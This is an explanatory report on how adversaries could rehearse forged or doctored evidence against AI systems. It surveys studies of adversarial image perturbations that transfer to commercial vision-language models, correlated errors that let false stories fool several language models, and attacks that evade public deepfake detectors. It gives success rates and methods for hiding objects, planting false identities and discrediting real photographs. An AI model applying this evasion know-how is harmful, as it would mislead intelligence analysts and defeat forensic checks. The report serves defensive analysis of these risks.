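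In one experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and Japan's surrender in 1945, so that the encoders matched each photograph to the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models whether the photographs were authentic, five times per photograph.

| Model | Answers calling the event fake |
|---|---|
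| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

Claude, the most resistant model, still gave the wrong answer 15 times out of 40. For seven of the eight photographs, every model was wrong at least once in five tries. The photographs show famous events, so the models had plenty of other knowledge that contradicted the false answer. They would have much less such knowledge about a photograph of an obscure airfield.

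The experiment also suggests that the state could discredit a genuine photograph instead of faking one. If someone leaked a real photograph of the launchers, the state could flood social media with copies altered so that AI models dismiss them as fake. An agency that collected one of those copies might discard real evidence. This would work only if the agency had no clean copy or did not compare it with the altered one.

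### Hiding is easier than planting

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used photographs of ten public figures and altered each one nine times, once to resemble each of the others. They asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 altered images. They left out GPT and Claude, which refuse to identify people.

| Model | Missed the true person | Named the chosen person | Did neither |
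|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% | 62.2% |

The last column, the first figure minus the second, covers cases in which the model recognised neither the true person nor the intended false one. A hiding attack only has to move the image's arrow away from its starting point, while a planting attack has to bring it close to one particular place. So a state could be fairly confident of making a model overlook its launchers, but relying on a model to report launchers in an empty field would be much riskier.

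Attacks can also hide prohibited content from models that screen images. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images, then asked two commercial models whether the images were safe. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. An adversary would want a similar failure in an agency's automatic triage, which also has to pick out a few important images from many ordinary ones.

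A hiding attack may not need a surrogate that resembles the target. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares attacks built on a single ResNet-50, an image classifier with no language abilities. The researchers tested them on 100 images against two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. When asked an open question about the main object in the picture, the models failed in 51% to 82% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. When asked directly whether the picture showed the true object, they failed in 38% to 61%. An agency might therefore catch more hidden launchers by asking its model "Is there a launcher here?" than by asking it to describe the scene.

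Planting a false subject was easier when it was similar to the true one. Zhang and colleagues' attacks made models name the chosen person in 52% of cases when a man was to be mistaken for another man, but in only 23% when a man was to be mistaken for a woman. The experiment included only ten people, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds for other subjects, a state would find it easier to pass off one type of aircraft as another than to make a model report a missile base that isn't there.

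The size of the change mattered more. The models almost never named the chosen person with a change of 4/255, but did so in 56% to 78% of cases with a change of 16/255. The larger change is also easier to see, so a forger has to weigh the risk of failing to fool the model against the risk that an analyst will notice.

### Images full of text

Text in an image makes the image harder to use in an attack, probably because vision-language models are good at reading. Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of a news article about a man's arrest for drug dealing and tried to make models identify the man as Elon Musk. The attack failed on every model when they altered only the photograph, but when they altered the whole screenshot, including the words, Grok and Qwen named Musk every time. Gemini and Llama did not name Musk but also failed to recognise the real subject, and GPT and Claude declined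 to answer.

A second article's headline named the right person, but all the models except Llama still answered "Musk" every time. When asked what the article said about the person, instead of who the person was, the model read the headline and reported the correct name.

Attacks on photographs of medicine boxes needed a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual one. At that strength, the researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement, and five of the six models produced answers calling the drug safe in pregnancy. The models' answers still often mentioned the original text.

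This makes the attack poorly suited to scanned memos, identity papers and other documents that convey their meaning mostly in words. A forger would do better to change the words, which is a different problem from changing pixels. Aerial photographs lack this protection because they contain almost no text.

Long answers can also give the attack away. When researchers gave Grok an altered picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, it warned that the drug could harm a baby. But its explanation named Roaccutane, the drug the picture had been altered to resemble, which an attentive reader would have noticed. When the researchers asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same false warning without naming Roaccutane. Software that labels each image with one word would also give an analyst no such clue.

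The usual ways of checking a picture may not help much either. Google's reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. Three of the models also failed to recognize the same person in an original portrait and its altered version, even side by side. But when asked which of the two had been altered, all three picked the right one because of its visible noise. An agency could therefore ask its model about signs of tampering as well as content, though it would usually have only one version of the picture to show the model.

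### Newer attacks and newer models

Yanpei Liu and three colleagues introduced the idea of attacking several models at once in a 2016 paper, and the ETH Zurich team used their formula. Since 2025, researchers have refined the approach for vision-language models. Nie and colleagues compared seven methods on ten leading commercial models, using 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. They paired each photograph with an unrelated target scene. An attack succeeded if another language model judged that the commercial model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target were much the same.

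| Method | Year | Surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 2025 | One CLIP model | 0.6% |
| AnyAttack | 2025 | Three encoders | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | 2025 | Three CLIP models | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 2025 | The same three | 44.0% |
| MPCAttack | 2026 | Those three and two other models | 64.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 2026 | Four CLIP models | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | 2026 | The same three as M-Attack | 77.1% |

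Some of the ten also have open-weight versions, but the closed ones were no safer. O-Attack, the researchers' own method, succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT 5.4, 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. It was more than twice as successful as M-Attack with the same three free models as surrogates, so the improvement came from using them better. An agency that tested its model against the attacks of 2025 and found it fairly safe would have had to test again a year later.

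The success rates depend heavily on the budget. On six of the ten models, O-Attack's average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. The scoring requires only that the two descriptions broadly agree, so a forger who needs a model to report a particular type of missile would succeed less often.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) added a step in which the attacker covers parts of the picture and asks an open vision-language model what the picture shows, to learn which parts matter most. Their attack succeeded in up to 93% of attempts on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying any of them beforehand. When they queried the target model instead of the open one, the success rate reached 97%. These are the best results, not averages, but they suggest that an open model can supply most of the guidance an attacker needs.

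The newest commercial models with published results date from the summer of 2026. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five of them in August, again at 16/255, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). Their attack succeeded 55.7% to 61.4% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. American agencies can already buy GPT-5.6. Developers have since released stronger models, which may respond differently.

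Older attacks tend to work less well as models change. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack gives a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same attack on GPT 5.4. The two teams may have scored success differently. Jia and colleagues used the same scoring throughout and found that MPCAttack's average success rate fell from 58.9% on six slightly older commercial models to 45.2% on the five newest. If a state plants a doctored photograph in an archive, the agency's model may change several times before anyone looks at the picture, so an attack that works today may fail by then.

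Better reasoning has not solved the problem. When Nie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason at length before answering, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The error is in what the encoder passes on, so a model can reason carefully and still reach a false conclusion.

Ordinary handling of the file did not remove the attack either. Jia and colleagues tested six clean-up methods on 100 image pairs and six commercial models. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with no clean-up and 80.3% after JPEG compression, the standard way to shrink photo files. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, cut the success rate to 60.5%. The best method, a program trained to remove this kind of tampering, cut it to 58.7%. Compression, one of the two obstacles a doctored file faces on its way into a model, therefore does little to stop the attack.

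Resizing could be a bigger obstacle to attacks that use satellite imagery. The source photographs in these tests were only 224 pixels wide and high. A satellite scene is far larger, so an agency's software would have to shrink it or cut it into tiles, and the attacker would not know how the software did this.

### Where transfer fails

Attacks built on one surrogate are much less reliable. *Grounding-Driven Attack* reports results for hiding attacks built on a single CLIP model with a budget of 8/255. Across eight attack methods and three open vision-language models, success rates ranged from 13.4% to 55.4%. The best method worked best on LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder, and succeeded only 39.0% and 41.2% of the time on the other two models. So a state that used one popular encoder as its only surrogate would often fail, even at the easier task of hiding something.

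*Grounding-Driven Attack* attributes failures to transfer between models to differences in which parts of a picture matter to each model. The researchers mapped the fifth of each picture that mattered most to each model and measured how much the maps overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. LLaVA's map overlapped with that of a large CLIP encoder by 0.112, roughly the same as two random selections of that size would (about 0.11). An attacker who concentrates on the parts that matter to the surrogate may therefore use much of the allowed change on parts that the target ignores.

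However, the same researchers got much better results on closed models when they used three CLIP surrogates and varied the images during the search. Their attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 81.7% on the much newer GPT-5.4. A change that fools several surrogates may also fool a model that relies on different parts of the picture. The two figures give no sign that OpenAI's models had become harder to fool in this way.

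Transfer is also less reliable when the attacker wants to change how a model behaves rather than what it recognises in an image. Some altered images are jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and others carry hidden instructions for it to follow. In 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find image jailbreaks that transferred between vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues cite this among several findings that such attacks transfer unreliably, while attacks that make a model misrecognise a picture transfer consistently. They think this is because misrecognition attacks exploit basic image features that different models share.

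*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that changes to a model's internal numbers rarely carry over to other models. This supports a similar explanation, that an attack that depends on the details of one model's representation has little effect on another. However, *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some images of this kind also worked on commercial chatbots, succeeding in over half of attempts on two of them, according to an automatic judge.

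The weak transfer of jailbreaks offers little reassurance about planted evidence. The state with the airfield needs the agency's model only to misrecognize the evidence and honestly describe what it appears to see. That doesn't require the model to break any rule, and misrecognition is the kind of attack that transfers best.

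## Whether language models fall for the same false stories

Much of the material an intelligence agency analyses is text, such as reports, intercepted messages and translations. The state with the airfield can rehearse its forged memo by writing twenty versions, giving them all to every language model it can get, and keeping the one that most of the models treat as true. To bury a genuine message, it can look for wording that the models omit from summaries or summarise wrongly.

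Whether the chosen version also works on the agency's model depends on how often language models make the same mistakes. They make the same mistakes on exam questions and similar tasks much more often than chance would predict, but there is less evidence about whether they fall for the same false stories.

### Rehearsal by plain trial

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist Thomas Germain, who tested this by publishing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited a championship that does not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. Gizmodo later found that Google's AI summary no longer named any journalist.

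*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested how well language models tell true news from false after it was rewritten in a more emotional style. The models did worse than guessing on the most damaging of four sets of rewrites. In one test, two of the sets cut accuracy to about 37%, while the other two left it at about 59%. The two more damaging sets also did the most damage on two other collections of news, so a forger who compared styles on one collection would learn something about which styles work on the others.

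But a forger who keeps whatever a model rates as credible can end up with stories that are true. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write misleading stories about recent events, then used GPT-4o-mini to select the 8,201 of 10,794 that seemed credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of the selected stories and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and eight misleading. They could show none to be false. A forger who wanted to spread a particular lie would have to check that the selected stories still contained it.

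The forger also has to give the surrogate the same task as the target. Kanaan and colleagues showed five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, and asked them to rate each notice before acting on it. The models then acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A forger who asks a chatbot whether a memo is genuine may therefore discard a draft that would have passed through a pipeline that only summarises.

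### What a shared mistake is worth

Suppose a forger tests false stories on one model before using them on another, and each model misjudges 10% of false stories. If the models' errors are independent, 1% of stories fool both, and a story that fools the first model still has only a 10% chance of fooling the second, so rehearsal doesn't help. If the second model misjudges 60% of the stories that fool the first, 6% of stories fool both, and rehearsal raises the forger's chance of success from 10% to 60%.

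Researchers call mistakes that coincide more often than chance predicts correlated errors. They often measure them with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models always err together. If both models have the same error rate p, the chance that one errs when the other does is

p + ρ × (1 − p).

At an error rate of 10%, a correlation of about 0.56 gives the 60% in the example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same correlation among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and they were right 91% to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong in roughly 60% of cases.

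A forger who had only a small open-weight model would have learned much less. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of such models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. The six frontier models tested were wrong about 11% of the time on average, which would rise to only about 14% on questions that a small open model had got wrong. The researchers did not test the largest open-weight models, which might be better stand-ins for frontier models.

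These percentages apply most directly to a forger who writes many drafts independently and keeps one that works. A forger who instead keeps revising one draft to suit a single surrogate model may exploit that model's peculiarities, as image attacks built on a single encoder do.

### What makes models err alike

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, against 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% by chance. Unlike the 60% in the worked example, this 60% measures how often two mistaken models make the same mistake, not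 how often both are mistaken. Shared wrong answers matter most to a forger who wants the agency to reach one particular false conclusion.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared a basic design, were similar in size or were more accurate. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about seven percentage points to agreement and a shared design about eight. On Helm, a shared company added only two points, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than five. Some pairs gave similar answers for no visible reason. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

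*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how similar models are that corrects for the agreement between accurate models that comes from both being right. Even with this correction, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. An agency that buys a better model may therefore make it easier for an adversary who can get a comparable one to rehearse a deception.

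Later work suggests that sharing a developer makes only a modest difference to how closely models' errors match. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models from different companies correlated at 0.42, and those of three Gemini models at 0.40. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on a mix of tasks and found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. Using the very same model makes a much larger difference. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on making rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, against 0.59 for answers from different models.

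By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the two best performers on 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, made nearly unrelated errors, with a correlation of 0.12. The average correlation among eight weaker models was 0.90. Capable models evidently do not share their mistakes on every kind of task, so a forger cannot assume that a story that fools one good model will fool another.

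Forecasting is closer to an intelligence estimate than most of these tasks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 real events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But some correlation is inevitable with this measure, because two forecasters who both put an event at 50% are wrong by the same amount if it happens, even if they reasoned differently.

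### Stories that fool every model

A careful forger would look for a story that fools all the available models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families could judge if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine models disagreed with the majority of human readers on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. Some of the items were ambiguous, so not all 51 were clear mistakes.

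Kohli also calculated how many independent models the nine were worth. For k models with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent models. This limits what a forger can learn by testing on more models and what an agency can learn by consulting more of them.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all models fail on the same problem. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so it is imprecise. If the same is true of false stories, a few could fool almost any model, and testing on a varied set of models would be a good way to find them.

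### Tests with false stories

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to deceive the models. Audits of chatbots come closer to testing how models handle planted evidence. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found somewhat better results. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected a claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. But the chatbots could search the web, where reporters and fact-checkers may already have debunked a well-known falsehood.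 They would find no such reporting or fact-checks on a forged memo that only the agency had seen.

Average failure rates do not show whether chatbots fail on the same stories, but NewsGuard found that two chatbots repeated the same false story about a petition against Taiwan's president. DeepSeek repeated it from Russian state media, and Microsoft's Copilot took it from a fake news site. When NPR asked about the petition, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A forger who had rehearsed this story on DeepSeek would have correctly expected Copilot to repeat it, but would have been wrong to expect the same of ChatGPT.

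The surrogate model's country of origin can matter too. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A Chinese forger who tested such a story on a domestic chatbot might get a refusal, which would not show how an American model would assess the story.

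Some weaknesses are so common that a forger may hardly need to rehearse. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) inserted each of its false claims into several real news articles. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 57% of the false claims when the articles were copies and 67% when they were paraphrases. Meta's Llama 3.2 accepted between 56% and 62%. Both models treated repetition as confirmation. When software grouped related articles and showed the models only one from each group, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims and 14% of the paraphrased ones, and Llama 3.2 accepted 7% and 9%. Grouping the articles helped less when the paraphrases added invented details, and it made both models reject a few more true claims.

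### The translation study of 2020

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) gave an early demonstration that deceptive text can carry over to commercial products. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, they trained copies of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-to-German systems on those systems' translations. They then used gradients on the copies to find small changes in wording that would turn a chosen word into its opposite. Of the changes that worked on a copy, 22% also worked on Google's system, 12% on Bing's and 23% on Systran's. In a related attack, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C, which is mild.

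The copies were good stand-ins because they resembled the originals. When the researchers instead used a model trained only on public data, 8.8% of their attacks also worked on Google's system.

They also found a string of odd words that made Bing omit both the string and the text that followed in 76 of 100 tests. An analyst who read only the translation would not have known anything was missing, though anyone who looked at the original would have seen the gibberish. The study describes the products of April 2020, so its success rates are a poor guide to current ones.

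### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for the situation Comiter warned about, in which many institutions rely on the same model and so fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution even when society would be better off with less precise but independent judgments.

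Using different models only partly solves the problem because their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but the gap shows how much the models' judgments overlapped. If several allied agencies ran different models on the same forged memo, they could mistake a shared error for independent confirmation. When one model checks another's work, it will tend to miss the errors that both make.

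Taking a vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so an agency might learn more by investigating disagreements than by counting votes.

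A weaker model can be useful for this if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent models, and that adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

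## Testing forgeries against public detectors of synthetic media

Planted material may also have to get past a detector of synthetic or manipulated media. Many detectors are free for anyone to download, and anyone can pay to use others. Public detectors therefore help forgers as well as their targets, because a forger can run every forgery through one and discard those it flags.

### How detectors work

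Most image detectors are classifiers trained on large sets of real and generated pictures. Some detect faint traces in the pixels, such as the regular patterns that many generators leave when they enlarge a small image to full size. Others add a simple classifier to a ready-made vision encoder such as CLIP. Reconstruction-based detectors pass a picture through part of an image generator and measure how much it changes, because a generator usually reproduces synthetic images more closely than real ones.

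Video detectors can also look for inconsistencies between frames, or between a speaker's lips and voice. Audio detectors look for traces of synthesis in the sound wave, or in how its frequencies change over time. Text detectors often measure how well a language model can predict the wording, since generated text tends to contain fewer surprising words.

Public detectors look for signs of synthesis or editing, which many deceptions lack. Photographing an inflatable launcher or typing a false memo requires neither. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* notes that finding no sign of AI in a recording does not rule out a human impersonator.

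A detector's user also has to choose a reporting threshold. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) used a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real images, a rate they considered high because so few pictures in circulation are synthetic. At that rate, an agency that checked a million genuine photographs would get 50,000 false alarms. It would probably choose a stricter threshold, which would miss more forgeries.

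Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every fake as more genuine than every real item has an AUC of 0.

### What a forger gains by discarding failures

If a detector catches a share d of forgeries and the outcomes are independent, a forger who makes n of them has at least one that passes with probability

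1 − dⁿ.

If a detector catches 90% of forgeries, the chance that at least one of ten gets past it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it catches 99%, the chance is only about 10% with ten forgeries but about 87% with 200. Generating 200 pictures costs very little, so even a good detector is weak protection against a forger who can use it freely and doesn't need one particular picture. Carlini and Farid gave the example of someone who wants a portrait for a fake social media account, where almost any face will do. The state with the airfield has less freedom because its picture has to match the site, but it could still vary the clouds, light and parked aircraft.

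In practice the outcomes are not independent. Ten versions of a picture from the same generator may all contain the same traces, so a detector that catches one may catch them all. In the extreme case, the chance stays at 10% however many versions the forger makes. Using several generators can reduce this problem.

The 65% is also only the chance of passing the detector used for rehearsal. If the agency has a different detector that misses 40% of the forgeries that pass the public one, the chance that the forger finds a forgery that passes both is 0.65 × 0.4, or 26%. As with language models, rehearsal does not improve a forgery's chances against the agency's detector if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Even then, in the 35% of cases where nothing passes the public detector, the forger can give up and release nothing, which avoids alerting the agency.

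A forger with a detector's parameters can do more than discard failures. They can compute gradients and alter a rejected forgery until it passes.

### What governments publish and buy

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has released many detectors to the public. Its Semantic Forensics programme, which began in 2020, developed software to detect false media, attribute it to a source and judge whether its maker had a malicious purpose, according to DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog*. In March 2024 the agency opened a catalogue of the programme's open-source tools for researchers and companies (DARPA, 2024). It also announced AI FORCE, a series of public contests to build detectors of AI-generated images.

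The programme ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses* explains that the agency has since been transferring the technology to the US government and working with industry to sell it. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that DARPA contracted Aptima for the commercial work. Government analysts may therefore be using detectors closely related to those in the public catalogue, but DARPA does not specify which tools went to which agencies.

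The evidence is better for one commercial supplier, the American AI company Hive. In December 2024 Hive announced a contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The contract had an initial term of two years, and Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive* put its value at $2.4 million. Hive said it would support the intelligence community with detectors for video, images and audio that run offline on the customer's own premises.

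An adversary cannot query the offline version, but Hive also sells image detection to the public as an online service. A forger who tests pictures on the public service would be rehearsing on a product from the agency's supplier, and possibly the same model. The announcement does not cover how closely the two versions match.

### The first clear demonstration

Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that had seemed unusually reliable because it was trained on images from one generator, ProGAN, yet also recognised images from ten others. With full access to its parameters, they could make it accept half of a set of fake images as real by changing 1% of the pixels in each by one brightness level. Fooling the detector took changes about a tenth as large as those needed to fool ordinary image classifiers.

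They then attacked it without using its parameters. They trained a smaller detector of their own, also on ProGAN images, and altered fakes to fool that one. When they gave the same altered images to the original detector, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The attack worked even though the smaller detector's own AUC on unaltered images was only 0.85. However, they knew that the original detector had been trained on ProGAN images.

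Making real photographs look fake was harder. With full access to the detector, the researchers had to change just under 7% of the pixels to make it classify half of the photographs as fake.

### From one detector to another

Later experiments with more detectors show that an attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) altered real and generated images to fool seven detectors, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the AUCs of two of these detectors after different attacks. Both had AUCs above 0.9 on unaltered images.

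| Attack built on | Target that uses CLIP | Convolutional target |
|---|---|---|
| One of two other detectors that use CLIP | 0.08 or 0.20 | 0.94 |
| A modified version of the convolutional target | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| All six other detectors together | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A forger with only one surrogate would have achieved almost nothing if it was of the wrong type. Using all six would have removed the need to know the target's type, though the six included detectors closely related to each target. The researchers also tested images made using all seven detectors against five that other teams had trained independently. The AUCs of three fell from 0.70–0.89 to 0.56–0.67, while those of the other two fell from 0.78 and 0.93 to 0.15 and 0.34, respectively.

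These alterations were large enough that Eddoubi and colleagues declined to call them imperceptible. JPEG compression reduced the attack's effect on the three detectors that use CLIP by roughly 30% to 50%, but barely changed it on the other four. A forger who posts a picture on a website that compresses uploads therefore can't rely on a rehearsal with the original file.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran a larger test with 60 detectors of manipulated faces. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector in turn, using two attack methods and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Almost every altered fake fooled the detector it was built against, but the average success rate on other detectors was 7.2% with one method and 19.5% with the other. With the second method, success was about 21 percentage points higher when the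 targeted detector and the other detector had the same kind of pretraining, and about 19 points higher when they were trained on the same fakes.

In the same study, Mamede and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 64.5%, for forgers with many surrogates. They took all the altered versions of each fake and counted a success if any one fooled the target, excluding surrogates that had the target's exact design or all of its training fakes. A forger would have to know which version to release, and would usually need the target's answers to find out. The 64.5% is therefore an upper limit for this set of surrogates and attacks, and a forger who chose one surrogate blindly should expect a rate closer to the lower averages. The detectors were also fairly weak before any attack, with an average AUC of about 0.75 on a mixture of fakes.

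How well an attack transfers between two detectors can depend on which one it was trained on. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trained attacks on each of two detectors and tested them on the other. The target detector caught 16.8% of the forgeries in one direction and 47.8% in the other. A forger with access to only one of the two detectors cannot tell which result to expect.

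An attack on one reconstruction-based detector can also work on others, so a forger can succeed without guessing exactly which one the target uses. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026) tested detectors built around parts of three image generators and found that an attack on any one of them also worked on the other two. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that attacks on such detectors can carry over even when the attacker knows neither the target detector's training data nor its method.

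### Forgeries found in circulation

Many forgeries pass detectors without any of this work. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. They tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium. The detectors' AUCs fell from between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets their developers had used to between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new material, so several did no better than guessing.

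Background music, a common feature of the material, reduced the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made them miss many more fakes, even after retraining on part of the collection. A forger could discover this weakness by testing the same recording with and without music. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors.

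New generators also cause problems for detectors. *DF26* (2026) found that two video detectors did substantially worse on clips from commercial generators than on those from open-source ones, and that one detector performed close to chance on three kinds of public-speaking video. The clips also differed in other ways, so the type of generator may not fully explain the gap. Still, a forger might gain more by changing generators than by calculating an attack on the detector.

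These results are of little use for predicting how well detectors work on pictures of airfields, because Chandra and colleagues removed images and videos without realistic faces, and Mamede and colleagues tested only faces. A detector that relies on flaws in faces, such as a badly blended chin, may not work on satellite photographs.

### The dispute over publishing detectors

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) gave the dispute over access to detectors its name in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, which argued that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. Tech Policy Press' *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* concludes from this that the detectors most people can use may also be the least useful, and favours different levels of access for different users.

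The people who most need detectors often work without the support of an agency. WITNESS (2021), a human rights organisation, wanted journalists and community groups around the world to have access to detectors, including free and open ones, but acknowledged that wider access had to be reconciled with the risk of evasion. Wider testing could also reveal gaps that developers have missed. For example, detectors still do worse on languages missing from their training data, and journalists who work in those languages are well placed to notice.

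Publishing a detector also lets other researchers find its faults. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled one detector, they saw a regular grid that matched the blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected that the detector had learned a quirk of its training files. Its developers could find and fix such a fault, but a forger could exploit it first. Carlini and Farid published their findings but withheld their code to make the attacks slightly harder to reuse.

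The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested releasing a detector's code to trusted organisations at once and to everyone else six to twelve months later. This could work reasonably well against ordinary fraudsters, who need results quickly, but it would work less well against an intelligence service, which can wait or try to get the code from a trusted organisation. Chandra and colleagues restrict their collection of fakes to verified researchers because forgers could use it to develop methods that evade detection. Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that there was no "best" approach.

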